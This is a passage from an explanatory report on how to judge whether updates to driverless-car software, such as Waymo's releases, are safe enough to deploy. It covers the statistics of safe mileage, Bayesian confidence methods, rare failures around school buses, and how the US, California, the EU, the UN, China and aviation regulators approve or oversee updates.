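3 / 24 million = 12.5 per 100 million miles

or about ten times the human rate. A clean record over that distance is what one would expect from a good release, but a bad one could easily have it too.

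| True death rate of the release | Deaths expected in 24 million miles | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 0.3 | 74% |
| Five times as high | 1.5 | 22% |
| Ten times as high | 3.0 | 5% |

More common events provide more evidence. At Waymo's present rate, a release would have about 16 injury crashes in six weeks, compared with 90 for human drivers, so six weeks is plenty of time to show that it has a lower injury crash rate than they do. It is also long enough to detect a release that doubles the rate, to 32 crashes. An increase of a quarter, to 20, could not be distinguished from chance variation, which could easily put the count anywhere from 8 to 24.

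Waymo deals with the shortage of data by pooling all its releases. It points out that researchers have long done the same with other safety features, even combining several manufacturers' emergency braking systems, and that recent driving dominates the total. About a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but it could easily miss a problem in the newest release. If the latest 24 million miles had three times the usual injury rate, the pooled rate would only move from 82 to 79 per cent below the human benchmark.

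### How much of the old evidence still counts?

On the strictest view, a system's past record proves nothing once the system changes. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own. Taken literally, the standard would reset the mileage count to zero every six weeks, and no fleet of the present size could ever reach 240 million miles. Salako and colleagues find this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but seldom does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

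Bayesian methods offer a way to do this, because they combine a stated degree of confidence with new evidence. The danger is that the answer may depend on a starting assumption that nobody can justify. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, reduce that danger with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, such as being 90 per cent confident before road testing that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. After n miles without a death, it comes down to

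odds afterwards = odds before × e^(n(p − ε))

where p is the death rate the assessor wants to rule out and ε is the much lower rate the designers were aiming for. Confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent means 19 to 1. The miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.

Zhao and colleagues used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the rule of three requires 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident needs only 69 million, while one who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. That initial confidence has to come from evidence other than road driving, perhaps from verifying a simple backup system. A researcher who had worked on the method said in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and still depend heavily on the initial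 confidence.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, extend the approach to a system that has changed. The assessor now needs a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one really was. They prove that as the old version's safe record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the new version at release approaches φ and goes no higher, so more safe miles by the old version cannot make up for doubt about the change.

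After release, miles driven without a death raise the odds that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver, by the same formula as before. If the starting confidence φ is 90 per cent, the human rate is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles and the design target is a hundred times lower, six weeks without a death would raise confidence to about 92 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 60 million miles, or 15 weeks, by which time the developer would have replaced the release twice.

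How much the old version's record proves about the new one depends almost entirely on φ, and the grounds for a high φ depend on the kind of change. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the car safely, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one failed too, and φ can be very high. Retraining a network gives no such assurance. The retrained network may even make fewer mistakes and leave the car less safe because, as Zhao and colleagues note, changing the network changes the failures that the car's safety systems must catch. Suppose the old network makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 90. If the new one makes only 50 but the monitor catches 35, the number that get through rises from 10 to 15.

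A developer could try to estimate φ from its release history. By the rule of three, 30 harmless releases in a row would put the chance of a harmful one below 10 per cent. At six weeks per release, that would take about three and a half years, and supporting a φ of 95 per cent would take about seven years. Waymo's school-bus release would have interrupted such a sequence.

Confidence in a new car also depends on how the assessor's prior belief is worded. Suppose the assessor knows only that cars built by a newer process are usually safer than cars built by an older one. A very long safe record for the old car can then lower the guaranteed confidence in its replacement. If the old car is exceptionally safe, the replacement is more likely to be one of the few that are worse. Salako and colleagues warn that informal safety arguments can easily miss such differences in wording.

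The quality of the records also limits what they can prove. A monitor can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a danger, and a log may record that it failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

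Developers can also limit their claim to the next stretch of driving, which is easier to support than a claim about the lifetime of the fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose using each period of safe driving to justify a somewhat larger next step. This suits a staged rollout well, though a new release midway raises the question of φ again.

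### A good average and a repeated failure

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, welcomed the IIHS results and said that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reported. He is right that such data is the better guide to average safety, but an average can hide a serious fault in a situation that accounts for very few of those miles.

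Suppose one mile in 1,000 involves some unusual situation in which a fleet has ten times as many injury crashes as human drivers. Everywhere else it matches Waymo's present rate of 0.67 per million miles. Its overall rate is then

0.999 × 0.67 + 0.001 × 37.7 ≈ 0.71

which is still 81 per cent below the human benchmark. The fault costs the average one percentage point.

The average leaves out many failures. The citations for passing school buses involved no collisions, and the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 happened on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes. Children seldom step out at the moment a car passes a school bus. If 15 cars a week pulled away too soon, and one in every 10,000 of those cars hit a child, the fleet would hit a child about once every 13 years, and the crash record would not show the problem until the first collision.

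Waymo's record implies 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and a failure beside a school bus does not cancel that reduction. The reduction doesn't excuse the failure, though, because the developer can fix it, or keep the cars away from schools at certain hours, without losing the benefit elsewhere. The failure may also endanger different people from those the reduction protects. Koopman and Widen warn that risk can shift from some people to others even as total risk falls. Children getting off a bus gain little from safer junctions if cars no longer wait for them.

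Failures in a rare situation need to be counted per encounter rather than per mile, which makes the statistics much easier. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped school bus a week and none pulled away early, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 after a single week, well within the life of a software release. Waymo's public files give miles by location and crashes by type but not the number of school-bus encounters, so outsiders can count the violations but can't calculate a rate.

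## Who decides that an updated system is safe enough to operate?

In the United States, the developer decides when to release an update, and it has the encounter counts that outsiders lack. Waymo's reviewers judge each version against the company's criteria, and no public body has to approve the software before it reaches the cars. Vehicle authorities in Europe and China have more power before an update is released, as do the agencies that certify aircraft. Even under these regulators, the manufacturer often makes the first judgement about whether a change is important enough to need approval.

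### Federal law acts after a defect appears

In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and may then sell them. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none of them tests how well software drives. NHTSA has long encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessments, but Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that these are voluntary and tend to be high-level descriptions, and that the agency does not approve or comment on them.

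NHTSA's main powers are for responding to defects. A manufacturer that finds a defect has five working days to report it and must then remedy it. The agency can also investigate complaints, press for a recall and, if necessary, order one. It can open a recall query if a remedy seems not to have worked.

In the school-bus case, NHTSA began a preliminary investigation in October 2025 after reports of violations, according to Claims Journal. The recall and the recall query came later, and each step followed incidents on the road. Waymo needed no permission to issue either the faulty release or the urgent fix, so it could install the fix without waiting for approval.

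### What a California permit controls

California requires a permit as well. The state's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. For cars, each stage of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about two hours, so the minimum can expose an unready system but provides almost no evidence about rare crashes.

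The company must also submit a safety case, which the DMV reviews, sometimes with outside experts. Covington points out that the DMV may refuse a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

Once a company has its permit, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires prior approval for seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
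- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a weather limit
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The list does not include changes to how the car drives within those limits. A company that wants to run its cars an hour later each night must update its safety case, drive 25,000 test miles and wait for approval, but it can retrain the network that predicts what other drivers will do and release the result at once. The list is practical because officials can check an operating area far more easily than a neural network. But the change that triggered the school-bus fault, as Waymo has described it, was of a kind not on the list.

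The DMV has stronger powers once the cars are in service. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then demand details of the incident, including the software version, which helps it link a fault to a release. It can reduce the company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a suspension or restriction but can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard, which was the reason it gave for its freeway order against Waymo.

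The DMV can also immediately suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall. A company therefore has a reason to finish its fix before filing a recall, although the five-day deadline limits how long it can wait.

These rules may not last. According to Covington, a truck drivers' union has promised to challenge them, prominent state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them, and some of the equipment requirements may conflict with federal law.

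### Approval before use in Europe, the UN system and China

Under type approval, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For driverless vehicles in the European Union, the main text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which requires evidence that the system does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a good overall record to offset repeated failures near school buses. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

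The authority examines the safety argument through spot checks and tests. It also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes the company uses to find and control risks. A certificate for that system lasts at most three years. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the vehicles' life.

Updates must follow UN Regulation 156, a separate rule on vehicle software. The manufacturer first assesses whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval before release. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the update. The vehicle must also record which software was running at each collision or emergency manoeuvre.

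The EU regulation does not ban systems that learn continuously, but it requires manufacturers to document how they process the data. A UN vehicle-forum document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs is stricter. It treats retraining as creating a new version, which needs fresh validation and assessment before a controlled update.

Europe has had little chance to try this system on a large robotaxi fleet. Its scheme for driverless vehicles limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, so registering a fleet the size of Waymo's as a single type would take three years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, but only for cars that park themselves.

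In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. It adopted two parallel texts, one a regulation for countries that use type approval and the other a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can put into their own law. Both rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service reports than on fixed tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers would have to report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

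UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month. However, the type-approval text, draft Regulation 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the official treaty notice for the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The working group's plans for 2026 and beyond, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, still list system updates as future work.

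China has gone further towards approving individual updates. Its industry ministry announced in 2021 that manufacturers may not add or update automated driving functions through software without approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened the filing rules for remote updates and barred manufacturers from using such updates to conceal defects. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. China's representative told the UN forum about a national regulation on automated driving, based on the global text but with more detailed provisions.

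| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Does a change in driving behaviour need approval first? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle law | In force | No |
| California deployment rules | In force since April 2026, with some parts phased in | Only if it involves one of the seven listed changes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since September 2022, amended in March 2026 | Yes, if it affects what the authority approved |
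| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Yes, if it affects what the authority approved |
| UN global technical regulation | Adopted in June 2026; countries have to write it into their own law | Depends on national law |
| China's rules on remote updates | In force | Yes, for automated driving functions |

### Aircraft that learned and aircraft that are still learning

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and later changes need approval too. A manufacturer can often handle a minor change under procedures the authority has already accepted, but a change to the logic of a collision-avoidance system is very unlikely to count as minor.

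In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished between "learned" AI, which finishes training before certification, and "learning" AI, which continues to train in service. Engineers can test a learned system in the exact form that will fly, and a retrained version is a new design to assess. A learning system may change soon after it enters service, so that the evidence from certification no longer applies, and it would need to be checked throughout its use.

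The roadmap is a plan rather than a set of certification rules. It allows a manufacturer to seek case-by-case approval for a network that stays fixed after training, but it provides no established way to approve an airliner that retrains itself between flights. ACAS Xa avoids this problem because its developers finished computing the table before certification and the table does not change in flight.

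Similarly, the March 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and only if the developer freezes the model before approval. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Neural-Fly would be a harder case under either approach, because only part of it stays fixed in flight.

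### Building the case for one update

A developer has to produce much the same evidence whether a regulator or its own safety board will review it. Suppose its cars pull over too late for ambulances, starting only when the siren is 60 metres away, and an update raises that distance to 150 metres. If an ambulance is gaining on a car by 15 metres a second, the car now has 10 seconds to get out of the way instead of 4.

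The update changes the safety case. Diemert and Weber describe the usual form of this argument as a tree, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, sets out what such a case should cover. Here, the main claim is that the cars give way to emergency vehicles without endangering anyone else. It depends on three smaller claims:

- The car detects the emergency vehicle early enough.
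- It chooses a safe place to stop.
- It does not stop for sirens that are going somewhere else.

The update strengthens the first claim, but the old tests are no longer enough to establish the last one, that the car ignores sirens it should ignore. A siren 60 metres away is usually on the same street, while one 150 metres away may well be on a parallel road.

In an impact analysis, engineers trace what else the change could affect. For example, a car waiting for a school bus may now detect an ambulance behind it and pull away. In a construction zone, pulling over could mean driving through the cones. Remote staff may get more calls from cars stopped for no clear reason. The analysis can cover only the connections engineers know about, but retraining a large network can also change behaviour that seemed unrelated.

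Regression tests check for those surprises by running the new version through situations the old one handled correctly. The law can set some of the pass criteria. Under the EU regulation, for example, if a vehicle cuts in front of a car travelling 60 km/h faster, the car must avoid a collision when the vehicle was visible early enough and more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. The developer should also test new combinations of situations, such as a stopped school bus with an ambulance approaching from behind.

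After release, engineers need to know whether each claim in the safety case remains true. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to these claims, with thresholds that show when a claim is in doubt. For this update, one indicator could be the share of irrelevant sirens that make a car pull over, with a limit of 2 per cent. The fleet's crash rate would be a poor substitute because it might take months to reveal the problem.

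### What a staged release can catch

Suppose the fleet has 3,000 cars, and each detects five sirens a day, four of which are not coming its way. The developer first installs the update on 30 cars, which detect 120 irrelevant sirens a day. If the new software makes the cars pull over for 10 per cent of these, engineers can expect 12 needless stops on the first day, but the 2 per cent limit allows only two or three. They can halt the release before it causes 1,200 needless stops a day across the fleet.

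A rarer fault would probably go unnoticed in the first stage. Suppose the update also makes a car pull away from a stopped school bus once in every 10,000 times it encounters a siren. The 30 cars encounter 450 sirens in three days, so the fault has only about a 4 per cent chance of appearing. The whole fleet encounters 15,000 sirens a day, so after full release the fault would appear on average three times every two days. The small first stage limits the harm while it lasts, but it gives little evidence that the fault is absent. Only targeted tests with school buses are likely to find it before full release.

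The developer also needs a way to undo an update. UN Regulation 156 requires that if an update fails to install, the vehicle can return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The regulation does not settle what to do when an update installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly. The developer should choose the threshold for a rollback before the release, when nobody is under pressure to defend the update. A rollback also restores the original fault, so in this example the cars would again be late in giving way to ambulances.

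### Delay against a fault in every car

The strongest argument for outside approval is that all the vehicles in a fleet make the same mistakes, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses endangers people along only one route. Waymo's urgent school-bus fix reached its whole fleet in less than two weeks, and a harmful update could spread just as fast. The company's own review had missed the school-bus fault, and it has a commercial interest in releasing new software. An independent reviewer might ask a question that nobody inside the company had thought of.

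But people remain exposed to the old fault while an update is under review. California's DMV has 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete, then up to 30 more to request corrections. If the DMV applied that full timetable to every update, Waymo's school-bus fix would have been delayed from 30 October until late January. Restricting the cars during school-bus hours would have reduced the risk in the meantime, but no similar restriction would work for a fault involving ambulances, which can appear anywhere at any time.

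Whether a 12-week review or a staged release is better depends on how dangerous the existing fault is. Suppose an update has a 10 per cent chance of introducing a new fault. Once the whole fleet has the update, the new fault would cause 20 dangerous events a day and take ten days to repair. The 12-week review would always catch the new fault. The staged release would put the update on 5 per cent of the cars for five days and catch the new fault in 80 per cent of cases.

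| Way of releasing the update | Expected dangerous events if the old fault causes 2 a day | Expected dangerous events if the old fault causes 0.2 a day |
|---|---|---|
| To every car at once | 20 | 20 |
| After a 12-week review | 168 | 17 |
| In stages | 14 | 5 |

The review does far more harm than it prevents when the old fault is the more dangerous one, and is slightly better than immediate release when it is the milder one. The staged release does best in both columns, but only because engineers usually notice the new fault during the first five days. If nobody is measuring the behaviour that went wrong, the engineers never catch the fault at that stage, and the staged figures rise to 30 and 21. Staging is then worse than releasing to every car at once, because it delays the repair of the old fault without detecting the new one. A regulator could therefore do more good by checking what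 a developer measures during a staged release than by repeating the developer's tests.

### Changes approved in advance

Some schemes try to keep outside review without requiring a new review before every fix. Since the end of 2022, American medical-device law has let a manufacturer submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

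The same idea could apply to driving software. Diemert and Weber's "adaptation model" is a specification of which settings may change and within what limits, including limits that depend on one another. A regulator might let a developer set the yielding distance anywhere between 60 and 200 metres, as long as needless stops remain below 2 per cent and the car passes every school-bus test. The developer could then release the 150-metre update as soon as it met those conditions. Retraining the siren detector would need a separate review.

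This works well for a setting with a clear meaning, but a neural network may have millions of weights, and a regulator could tell little about how the car drives from limits on each one. The regulator would have to limit measured behaviour instead, which tests can only sample. Limits on a single rule can also miss a change in the predictions that the rule depends on, as in the school-bus case.

Europe's safety management audits are another compromise. The authority checks how a company makes decisions, so it does not have to examine every small update. An audit can find a company that skips its tests, but a company that follows its procedures can still release a harmful version. Under its list of seven changes, California approves the limits of operation and leaves most driving behaviour within them to the developer.

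Regulators could also allow cautious changes immediately and review only those that make a car drive less cautiously. This is reasonable for a restriction that keeps cars off flooded roads or freeways. It is riskier for changes to driving behaviour, because caution towards one hazard can create another. In the example, the update to make cars give way sooner to ambulances could have caused 1,200 needless stops a day.
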